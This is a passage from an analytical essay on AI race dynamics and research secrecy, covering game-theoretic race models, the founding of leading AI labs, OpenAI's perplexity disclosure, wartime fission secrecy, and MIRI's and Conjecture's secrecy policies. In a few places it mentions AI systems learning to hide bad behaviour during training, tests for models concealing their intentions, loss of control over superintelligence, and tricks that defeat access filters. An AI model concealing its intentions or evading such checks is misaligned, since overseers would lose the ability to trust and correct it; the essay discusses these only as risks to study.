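Knowing that a rival is equally capable is dangerous only if cutting safety is likely to win the race. When two equally capable rivals know that they are equal, the equations give each a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5, as in the example above, this is 4/m. If m = 4, a competitor that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 60% of the time, and both rivals take every precaution. If m = 40, the same lead wins about 98% of the time, so both rivals cut their safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

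Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this usually reverses the case for secrecy. Publicity may make rivals race harder if they discover that they are close. But it also lets a state that is far behind see that racing is pointless, and lets a state that wrongly thought it was behind relax. These benefits outweigh the harm unless the race is highly decisive. The researchers also found that it was never more dangerous for states to know no one's capability, including their own, than for each to know only its own.

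How decisive a race must be for publicity to do harm depends on the model's other parameters. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, publicity became the more dangerous option once m, which measures decisiveness, passed about 6. Publicity can therefore do harm even when a tiny lead doesn't settle the race. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives only a 65% chance of winning, while a lead of 0.5, about the average gap in capability between two states, gives 95%.

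Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one and everyone is sure how to build it. That describes AI in 2026 better than it did in 2013, since frontier developers now largely improve on methods they know to work. This is a reason to be more wary of publishing capabilities now than in the field's early years. However, nobody has measured decisiveness (m) for AI, and companies may still not know in advance which ideas will work.

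Historical cases offer suggestive evidence. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, presumably hoping that the Americans would give up. Instead, the Americans believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that reliable information might have prevented the build-up. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it turned a slow American satellite project into a race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret during the 1970s and 1980s without prompting its rivals to do the same.

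These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, and each has other possible explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for example, might not have been able to build a bomb whatever they knew. In a plain summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested in safety, which the older model did not predict. They also cautioned against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

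### What the models leave out

Neither model fits warnings about AI very well. Both are about what competitors know of each other's capabilities, whereas a warning is mostly about what AI might do to everyone. Both also assume that every team knows exactly how dangerous a shortcut is. Real developers disagree about this, and a warning is mainly meant to change their minds. A developer who thinks disaster is impossible will cut corners whatever it knows about its rivals.

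A warning can also change what the competitors want, and the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues can show how much this matters. If a warning convinces both teams in the worked example that a disaster would be worth −1 rather than 0, losing to the rival is still 0.5 worse than winning, but a disaster is now 2 worse than winning instead of 1. This is equivalent to enmity falling from 0.5 to 0.25, which lowers the average risk from 23% to 12% when capabilities are public.

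Now suppose the teams hear only that whoever builds AI first will dominate the world. They may come to see a rival's victory as just as bad as a disaster, which would raise enmity to 1 and the average risk to 42%. In the same example, publicity about capabilities added only four percentage points. The teams' beliefs about defeat and disaster can matter far more than whether they know each other's position.

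Emery-Xu and colleagues found something similar when they varied the harm a disaster would cause. The more the states feared a disaster, the safer the race became, or its safety stayed the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models loss of control over superintelligence as a harm to both the developer and its rival that may exceed the value of winning. Governments choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under these assumptions, self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium even without goodwill between them. A warning that persuaded both governments that the harm would be this great would help bring about a moratorium, but if it persuaded only one, the other might keep racing.

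The older models also leave out time. Each team makes a single choice, so none can respond to its rivals' moves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. The chance of a disaster that hits both firms grows as capabilities get further ahead of safety knowledge. In some conditions both firms can sustain a slower pace, but this is harder if each can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that firms push the technology further into danger when they learn about each other late, because they remain too optimistic about the profits from going further. In these models openness encourages restraint, since a firm gains less by speeding up if its rival will soon notice.

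Companies may also choose what to reveal in order to discourage competitors. In October 2022 Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small model, about as capable as GPT-3, that people could run on their own computers. He wrote that this would help discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money, according to the email, which the blogger Willison reproduced after it came out in a lawsuit. But when OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, its success attracted competitors. A release can discourage small companies from competing while also pushing large ones to catch up.

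### Did the early warnings help create the leading companies?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anybody took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

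Altman was well placed to know why he had started OpenAI, though he knew less about DeepMind. He also had a motive to exaggerate, because Yudkowsky had been criticising companies like his. According to the newsletter, the post was retaliation. The post is better evidence that the advocates had some influence than that they had more than anyone else.

Other evidence supports the connection with DeepMind. Its founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel had also donated to the institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became one of the main funders of AI safety work, invested as well, though people sometimes overstate his part. Tallinn has said that he did not invest in the first funding round and that his fund joined the next two, ending up with about 1% of the company.

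OpenAI's founders had heard the warnings. Musk and Sutskever had been at the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. That May, Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. Altman had accepted that AI would be powerful and perhaps dangerous, and concluded that he should help build it, which is the reaction that advocates of silence fear. Yudkowsky later complained that the launch of OpenAI had destroyed a growing spirit of cooperation among developers.

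In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant of $30 million, and Karnofsky joined its board, in the hope of influencing how it handled safety. Amodei, who had discussed MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky and Karnofsky in 2013, worked at OpenAI until he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, a company they wanted to put more weight on safety. Tallinn led its first large round of funding in 2021. Of the three companies, Anthropic is the one where the safety movement's contribution is clearest, since its founders, early money and stated purpose all came partly from that movement.

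Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, said in an interview that the scientist Michael Nielsen thought one of the biggest effects of concern about AI risk had been the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, or that the effect was clearly bad. But if the creation of these companies sped up AI by even a few years, the harm, by the advocates' own standards, could outweigh much of the good their research had done.

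The usual reply is that others would have built such companies anyway. Google, Microsoft and Facebook all had money, computers and capable researchers. Neural networks started to win competitions in the early 2010s for reasons unrelated to Yudkowsky, and researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Some defenders add that the alternative was worse, because without DeepMind and OpenAI the leaders might have been financial firms or technology companies whose managers had never thought about existential risk.

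This reply is plausible about whether powerful AI would have arrived, but weaker about when. The large companies had the means to train big language models before OpenAI did, but OpenAI's success seems to have persuaded them to spend heavily on them. Three companies founded by people who already believed in transformative AI probably moved sooner than ordinary firms would have. Nobody can say how much sooner, because we can't observe what would have happened without the warnings. People also dispute whether safety-minded founders have made the technology safer, since each new company that set out to be more careful than the last also added a competitor.

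The history is also weaker evidence against public outreach than it seems. The people who went on to found and fund these companies heard about AI from friends, at small conferences and on specialist websites, so they are examples of selective engagement. Reaching rich and technically skilled people was more dangerous than reaching the public, because they could act on the idea themselves. The message was also not purely a warning. Yudkowsky's institute began by trying to build superhuman AI, and even after it changed its mind, its supporters often described a well-designed superintelligence as the best thing that could happen, which gave people a reason to want to build one.

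### "Powerful" and "uncontrollable"

In 2023 Karnofsky suggested how warnings about AI can go wrong. Someone who wants a friend to worry about AI needs to convince them that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. The friend will not care about the danger unless they first believe AI could be powerful, which is also the easier idea to understand. They may therefore accept that idea, miss the danger, and say that people they like had better build AI before anyone else does.

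Karnofsky describes this as choosing a "competition" frame over a "caution" frame. In the competition frame, what matters most is who builds powerful AI, so it makes sense to fund a favoured company or country and hurry. People in the caution frame worry that everyone could lose, so they want developers to slow down, test their systems and cooperate with rivals. Many people, including Karnofsky and Amodei, hold both views.

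Karnofsky was especially worried about national security officials, because he thought their culture focused more on staying ahead of other countries than on dangers all countries share. An official who heard that AI is dangerous could take that as a reason to get it before other countries do, as with a weapon. He said he had seen something like this happen several times but gave no examples, so outsiders cannot check how common it is. He did not think raising awareness had done more harm than good overall.

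His remedy was to change the message. He had doubts about telling people only that AI would be powerful or was coming soon, or only that it was dangerous, since "dangerous" also implies "powerful". A listener with a vague idea of the danger may also relax too early. If chatbots behave better after more training, for example, that listener may decide the problem has gone away, when the systems might only have learned to hide their bad behaviour.

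He most wanted people to understand that an AI system with the wrong goals could threaten whoever built it, because this removes much of the reason to be first. Winning a race to build a system that nobody can control doesn't give a country the advantage of a weapon it can point at somebody else. In the race models, this message makes disaster look worse relative to losing, while hearing only that AI will be powerful makes losing look worse. He also wanted people to know why tests of an AI system can be misleading, and to expect developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it.

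Karnofsky wanted listeners to understand the argument well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed discussion, which is much harder than spreading a slogan. He expected most success with people who hear from the same speaker often, such as friends or regular readers. A campaign that reaches millions of people for thirty seconds each can hardly produce that understanding, so his advice is of limited help with public outreach. Even a listener who fully understands the argument may still want to build AI. Altman and Amodei had both thought about the danger for years, and each decided that a careful developer should be among the leaders, so a better message might not have stopped them.

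### OpenAI publishes its position in the race

In November 2026 OpenAI published internal measurements of its progress to make it easier to slow AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. AI companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

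The figures concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. Pachocki reported the logarithm of perplexity on a sample of OpenAI's code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37% and GPT-4 about 40%.

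Small improvements in this score have come with large changes in what models can do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, models became far better at cybersecurity and mathematics, and at about 0.76, one model began to settle open mathematical problems. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also thinks that AI systems could quickly make many discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably could not keep up.

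He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross before meeting a specific safety goal. One goal might be to replace the current tools that monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Developers would then set a new limit and a new goal. They would also agree on how to test each new model and challenge its safety case by the time anyone first used it.

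Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. The disclosure puts OpenAI roughly in the position of the leader in a public race. Companies far behind may decide that they cannot catch up, while a close rival may cut corners to overtake it. As well as a warning, the essay gives every competitor a reason to aim for a score of about 0.76, because mathematical breakthroughs followed. One argument for publication is that rivals already knew OpenAI was among the leaders. Another is that a limit would be hard to keep if nobody could measure it.

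Perplexity is an imperfect basis for a limit, as Pachocki admitted. Companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. The score also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi pointed out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly. Most of that progress came from teaching models to reason, and a limit on perplexity alone would not have slowed it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspected that how OpenAI took the measurements might partly explain the shape of its graph.

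Microsoft quickly followed OpenAI's example. It used the same test data, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' scores are directly comparable because they also divide text into tokens in the same way, but most rivals' scores will not be. Anthropic had not published a score. Zvi thought securities law might be the reason, since the company had recently gone public and new disclosures were legally risky during its quiet period, which lasted until 14 December.

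The companies publish their own scores, and a company close to an agreed limit would have a reason to report a worse score than it had achieved. Khrushchev's missile claims misled the Americans because they had no reliable way to check them. The independent evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company could run the test themselves, on data the company had not chosen.

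## Has keeping safety research private worked?

OpenAI published figures that could help its rivals, but other researchers have withheld results because they feared how people would use them. Nuclear physicists tried this in 1939 and 1940, MIRI in 2018, and Conjecture, an alignment start-up, in 2022. The physicists' attempt is the easiest to judge because historians can now read papers from both the people who kept the secret and the people they kept it from.

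### Szilard asks the French to wait

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split releases enough new neutrons, they split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction can power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about chain reactions in 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart (1976) reports that British physicists thought his reaction wouldn't work, found secrecy alien and suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents.

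After news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a chain reaction he considered unlikely and Szilard by assuming it would happen.

In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that physicists might agree to hold back results about neutrons, and that he would send a cable if they did. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's team published their discovery that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing independently, and Szilard had just persuaded Fermi to have the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, delay the group's papers.

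Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released by each fission, which would show whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. At the end of March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf sent Paris a fuller plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to secure credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr agreed to it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

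Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team feared that others would publish first and leave them without money for research on nuclear power. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed by two refugees, and a news report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already published the main result. The French assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, but Weart found that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment.

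In April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Several German physicists and one in Britain alerted their governments to it. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. He calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous. But silence might have gained only a few months, since fission was a German discovery and the French and Columbia groups had detected the neutrons within days of each other.

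### American physicists censor themselves

After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis. He suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publishing, since they had not yet made their names. The government's uranium committee did nothing about secrecy, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

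In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn common uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which the Americans later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay the paper. A few weeks later, two physicists at Berkeley published their observation of the first step in the process. They had not noticed that their work was related to fission, so they saw no reason to keep it secret.

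The Berkeley paper drew protests from as far away as Britain, which helped settle the argument over secrecy. Gregory Breit, a physicist who had discussed the subject at length with Szilard, had begun organising censorship around the start of June, before the paper appeared. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and showed sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Within a few weeks, it controlled everything American journals published about fission, without government help. After the war, John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, drew up a list of 18 papers and letters for publication. According to APS News (2024), the list included two letters on plutonium, the first of which the journal had received in January 1941.

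Breit succeeded partly because few laboratories could do the work. Almost every important American physics paper also passed through Tate's office, so a handful of editors could stop publication. By June 1940 the German army was defeating France, and physicists who disliked censorship accepted it because the prospect of a German bomb worried them much more. One of them, Ernest Lawrence, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

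### Did the graphite secret stop a German reactor?

The best-known secret of 1940 concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was very scarce. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but he kept the result secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, made the same request. German physicists later concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and chose heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

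*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes the usual explanation of the German decision, that the physicist Walther Bothe made a careless mistake. In January 1941 Bothe and a colleague measured neutron absorption in the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity. They got 9.2 millibarns (millibarns express how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron). They attributed 1.7 to impurities and 7.5 to the carbon itself. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8.

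The correct figure for pure carbon is about 3.2. Bothe's result was too high partly because he, like Fermi, used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. He also underestimated the amount of boron, a very strong neutron absorber, in his graphite. He had burned a sample to measure the impurities in the ash, but much of the boron escaped during burning. Fermi's group did the same test in the same month and was equally puzzled by the missing boron. Park and colleagues think that even Fermi's original figure of 3.0 was nearly right only because of errors in his experiment.

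If Fermi had published his figure, the Germans would have had reason to suspect impurities. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron in April 1941. In its February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged that Bothe's graphite had contained a little boron, but still concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The Americans solved the problem with exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and German steelmakers were badly short of coke of any kind.

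Keeping the graphite result secret therefore probably did little to hinder Germany. At most, publication might have led its physicists to look for purer carbon a year earlier. A reactor alone would not have given Germany a bomb in any case. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, historians generally accept that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project because its officials and scientists believed that nobody could build a bomb in time for the war. Secrecy may also have misled friendly countries. Weart notes that the British, too, thought carbon was an unlikely choice.

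### A Soviet physicist notices the silence

In 1941 and 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov was an air force lieutenant trying to keep up with uranium research. The reference article *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* says he noticed that papers on the subject had disappeared from foreign journals and concluded that the work had become secret because other countries were building a bomb. According to the Linda Hall Library, he wrote to Stalin about this in 1942, after finding that Britain, America and Germany had published nothing on the subject for two years. The secrecy was noticeable because it covered a whole active field, whereas a few withheld papers would have been hard to notice.

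The Soviet Union had better sources than Flyorov's letter. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that in October 1941 a spy sent Moscow a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Information about German work then reached Stalin by another route, and in September 1942 he ordered a small project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. He made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

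Publications from before the silence had helped Soviet physicists as well. Two of them used a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, to calculate that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of uranium. Peierls had wondered whether to publish it. In February 1941, V.A. Maslov relied mostly on foreign papers when he told the Soviet defence minister that a chain reaction was possible (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Censorship came too late to hide the general idea, and it did not stop spies from later passing on details of the American design that the first Soviet bomb copied.

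### MIRI closes its research

In 2018, MIRI adopted its own secrecy policy, which it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most of what its staff discovered would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. This reversed the normal scientific practice of publishing unless there is a reason not to.

The research combined theory with a good deal of engineering, because MIRI's staff were building software to test their ideas. MIRI wanted "deconfusion", its term for becoming able to think about a subject such as alignment without accidentally talking nonsense. It was also looking for a new way to build AI systems that would be easier to understand and direct than the neural networks other researchers were training.

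Nate Soares, then MIRI's head, gave five reasons for the policy in a post that November:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk.
- Half-formed ideas were of little use to anyone else. Soares compared them to Michael Faraday's long laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.
- Researchers would make faster progress if they did not have to write up their work or justify their intuitions to a wide audience.
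- Insights about alignment might help other people build more powerful AI, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
- Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, it was better to examine it before telling the world than before telling a colleague.

Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why the danger of publishing was hard to judge. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower limits rather than single numbers. It makes errors easier to control but does not make computers faster, so a safety idea of that kind would be harmless to publish. Probability theory by itself cannot pick out photographs of cats, but it helped researchers invent systems that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its discoveries would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

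The claim about thinking freely is the most interesting of the five, because it would apply even if nothing MIRI discovered was dangerous. Soares wrote that researchers, including himself, avoided promising lines of thought when they had not yet worked out whether the results would be safe to share. MIRI reported that brainstorming went further at retreats where everyone knew that the ideas would stay private. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The people reporting the benefit already believed in the danger, and researchers who do not share MIRI's fears might gain nothing from privacy. A retreat also frees people from many other distractions, and MIRI did not describe any comparison of the ideas from open and closed sessions.

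MIRI also predicted five drawbacks. It would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. People elsewhere would progress more slowly without its insights, and MIRI would get less feedback from them. Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work was worth funding. Keeping secrets would also take time and strain relationships. MIRI planned to work hard on recruitment and was not very worried about slowing others down, but it expected to face most of the other drawbacks in full. It still thought secrecy would speed up its research overall. A doctoral student planning to work on similar problems replied that it would be frustrating to rediscover what MIRI already knew.

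### What MIRI's failure says about secrecy

In 2018 Soares wrote of the new research that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In December 2020 he announced that it had "largely failed". MIRI later explained that this meant neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the research to keep it as their main effort.

MIRI's failure is stronger evidence against its confidence in its own judgement than against secrecy. The problem may have been too hard, and open alignment research had not solved it by 2020 either. Secrecy may even have helped MIRI discover sooner that its approach did not work. But an outside critic might have found a fatal flaw in the first few months and saved the institute two years. No similar group worked on the same ideas in public, so there is nothing to compare MIRI with.

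Because the technical work stayed secret, outsiders could not judge whether the programme had failed for a good reason or MIRI had abandoned it too early, and they could not learn from its mistakes. Axios reported that Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, welcomed the policy in 2018 because it would produce data about the consequences of secrecy, but the main data it has produced are MIRI's own opinions of its work.

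It is just as hard to tell whether the policy prevented any harm. Soares conceded that leaks would matter less if the deep learning of the time was already close to producing very powerful AI, because there would be little time for MIRI's theories to influence it. The most capable models of 2026 descend from those methods. Publishing MIRI's results would probably have made little difference to their development, although nobody outside MIRI can rule out that one of the results would have mattered.

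### Conjecture sorts its projects

Conjecture tried to decide project by project what to keep private, rather than setting one rule for all its work, as MIRI did. Its 2022 *Internal Infohazard Policy* applies only to information that could help someone build more capable AI, such as code or theories for training neural networks faster. The policy even covers Conjecture's interest in a published technique for faster training, since revealing that interest might draw attention to the technique.

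Conjecture classed each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. Members of a named group, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation's, could know about a private one, and anyone could know about a public one. The project's leader chose the class with Connor Leahy, the chief executive, who acted as "infohazard coordinator". Anyone could ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy had to justify refusing. Any project that might conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start as secret.

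Releasing information was much harder than restricting it. Before anyone new could learn a secret, every member of the project had a chance to object, and Leahy could veto the addition. A project could move from secret to private only if all its members and Leahy agreed. To make a private project public, its members had to agree unanimously and then get the approval of a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. The company would dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, including its leaders.

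Conjecture explained these rules with arithmetic. If each person keeps a secret with probability p, and people's lapses are independent, the chance that n people all keep it is pⁿ. If p is 95%, a group of 30 has only a 21% chance of keeping the secret, while a group of five has a 77% chance. Real lapses are not independent, since one careless meeting can expose a secret to many people at once. The arithmetic still explains why a company would tell each secret to as few employees as possible.

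Conjecture partly acknowledged the policy's costs. It admitted that nearly all ideas are useful only as "brain food" for other people, so hiding them destroys most of their value. Many of its young employees had moved from other countries and socialised mainly with colleagues, so being unable to talk about their work could isolate them. Conjecture considered giving each secret project a trusted person who would provide emotional support while knowing only roughly what the project was about.

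Readers of the policy found other problems. One thought that consulting outsiders could delay a decision for months when it should take days. The same reader pointed out that Leahy would be the only person who knew every secret, so he would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with. Another noticed that a secret became harder to declassify as more people learned it, because each of them gained a veto.

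Conjecture's policy sets out what employees should do, but it does not show whether they did it or whether it helped. One reader asked the company to report on its experience after six months, but recognised that this might be hard to do without leaking something.

### Who was left to find mistakes?

The table compares the three attempts. The entries for MIRI and Conjecture mostly describe what they planned or expected, since there is little independent evidence of what happened.

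| | Physicists, 1940 | MIRI, 2018 | Conjecture, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of group | Fission researchers across America | One small institute | One start-up, with some secrets limited to a few people |
| Leakage | The Berkeley paper, then Soviet spies | Outsiders cannot tell | Outsiders cannot tell |
| Loss of criticism | Limited, because other specialists still read the papers | Expected to be substantial | Potentially severe, because even colleagues might not know of a project |
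| Loss of recruits | Young physicists had to wait for credit | Expected difficulty attracting and judging applicants | Preferred not to employ people who found secrets hard to keep |

The physicists had the largest group and lost the least criticism through secrecy. Breit's committee kept papers from the public but passed them to other experts, who could find mistakes. MIRI's staff could criticise each other, but they had all chosen to work on an approach that few others believed in. Conjecture went further by limiting what its employees shared with each other, telling them to consider whether a colleague really needed to know something before mentioning it.

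The German uranium project showed how such a rule can leave errors uncorrected. The army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle, who worked in the same secret programme, had corrected his measurement by finding boron in the graphite. This probably did not change the outcome for Germany, which was short of the coke needed to make graphite. A safety team whose members cannot see each other's work could make a similar mistake about whether a dangerous model is under control.

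### Private safety research when companies know more

The conditions that helped Breit are missing in AI. Researchers routinely post papers publicly online before a journal accepts them, so a few editors could not hold a result back. Safety researchers also have no common enemy. Some think a particular company is the greatest danger, while others work there because they think it is the most careful.

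Companies also hold most of the relevant knowledge. OpenAI kept its perplexity scores internal until November 2026, and outsiders still see little of how frontier developers train their models. An independent researcher who keeps a cheaper training method secret may be hiding it from companies that already use it. The researcher then loses the chance of criticism and credit without slowing anyone down. Because companies do not announce what they know, the researcher usually cannot tell whether the secret is worth keeping.

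Some outside discoveries will still be new, and a large company can use a published idea far more quickly than the small laboratories of 2018 could have. A researcher who finds a clear way to make models more capable therefore has good reason not to publish it. But that reason applies only to such results, and most safety research doesn't contain any. A test that reveals when a model is hiding its intentions, for example, becomes more useful as more developers run it. Soares accepted that MIRI's findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI to do any good.

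Safety researchers inside the companies can check their ideas on the most capable models, but their employers may keep even purely protective methods secret for commercial reasons. Secrets are also harder to keep there. If a thousand employees know something and each is 99.9% reliable, Conjecture's formula gives a 37% chance that nobody leaks it. Conjecture relied mostly on people's fear of ruining their reputations in a small field, and designed its policy to prevent accidental leaks rather than stop spies.

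Szilard's 1939 plan would have avoided some of the losses that MIRI accepted. It would have given researchers a dated record of their discoveries, and experts in several countries would have criticised the manuscripts before the public saw them. A similar arrangement for AI safety would need readers who understand frontier models well enough to find mistakes, but many of those people work for the companies that the researchers would want to keep their results from.

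## How can dangerous details reach some people and not others?

Szilard's plan would have sent manuscripts to a few laboratories while everyone else waited. AI companies and governments now have several ways to limit access similarly. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a developer can share a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, or only let people send it questions. It can describe what a model does without explaining how to train one. It can give access to everyone, to screened applicants or to a few named people. The table compares six common tools.

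| Tool | Who decides | Who gets in | What enforces the limit | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | A board at the laboratory | Colleagues, then readers of whatever the board clears | Employment contracts and the authors' cooperation | Commercial pressure, or another group publishes the same result |
| Staged release | The developer | Everyone, but only to weaker versions at first | The developer keeps stronger versions on its own computers | Somebody else builds the stronger version during the wait |
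| Controlled interface | The developer, sometimes with a government | Approved users | Identity checks, filters, records of use and the power to close accounts | Borrowed credentials, tricks that defeat the filters, refusals that block honest users |
| Coordinated disclosure | The finder of a flaw and the software's maintainers | Maintainers first, the public after a repair | Professional custom and an agreed deadline | Repairs come too slowly, or an attacker finds the same flaw |
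| Confidential report to government | Lawmakers, or a developer that volunteers | Named officials | Confidentiality rules | Officials cannot judge the report or have no power to act on it |
| Classification | Government officials | People with a clearance and a need to know | Criminal penalties and secure buildings | Spies, or secrecy that hides mistakes |

### Review before publication

Wasil and colleagues want each leading AI laboratory to have a review board drawn from its safety and security teams. Before releasing a paper or model, researchers would complete a questionnaire about how it might contribute to a catastrophe. The laboratory would store findings in a private archive with a time stamp, so researchers could later prove when they made a discovery.

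Such a board would have to consider how exciting a paper is as well as what it explains, because removing a few details would not reduce the paper's publicity. According to Wasil and colleagues, OpenAI's release of GPT-3 probably helped others build similar models, partly by revealing technical insights and partly through publicity.

The board's members would also work for the company whose paper they were judging. Publishing attracts investors and talented recruits, and Wasil and colleagues accept that safety will sometimes conflict with those interests. They also accept that keeping knowledge within a few leading companies helps only if those companies are fairly responsible.

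### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI first tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a text in unusually fluent paragraphs. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam or abuse. In February it described the full model but released only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters, or weights. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and let outside researchers study the larger versions.

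Many AI researchers disliked this. Some called it a publicity stunt, since newspapers were soon writing about an AI too dangerous to release. Others complained that nobody outside OpenAI could check how dangerous the model was, and that university researchers could not afford to train their own. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. They wanted to show that people with modest resources could reproduce the model. Connor Leahy, who later ran Conjecture, had also tried to copy it as a student but decided not to publish his version after talking to OpenAI.

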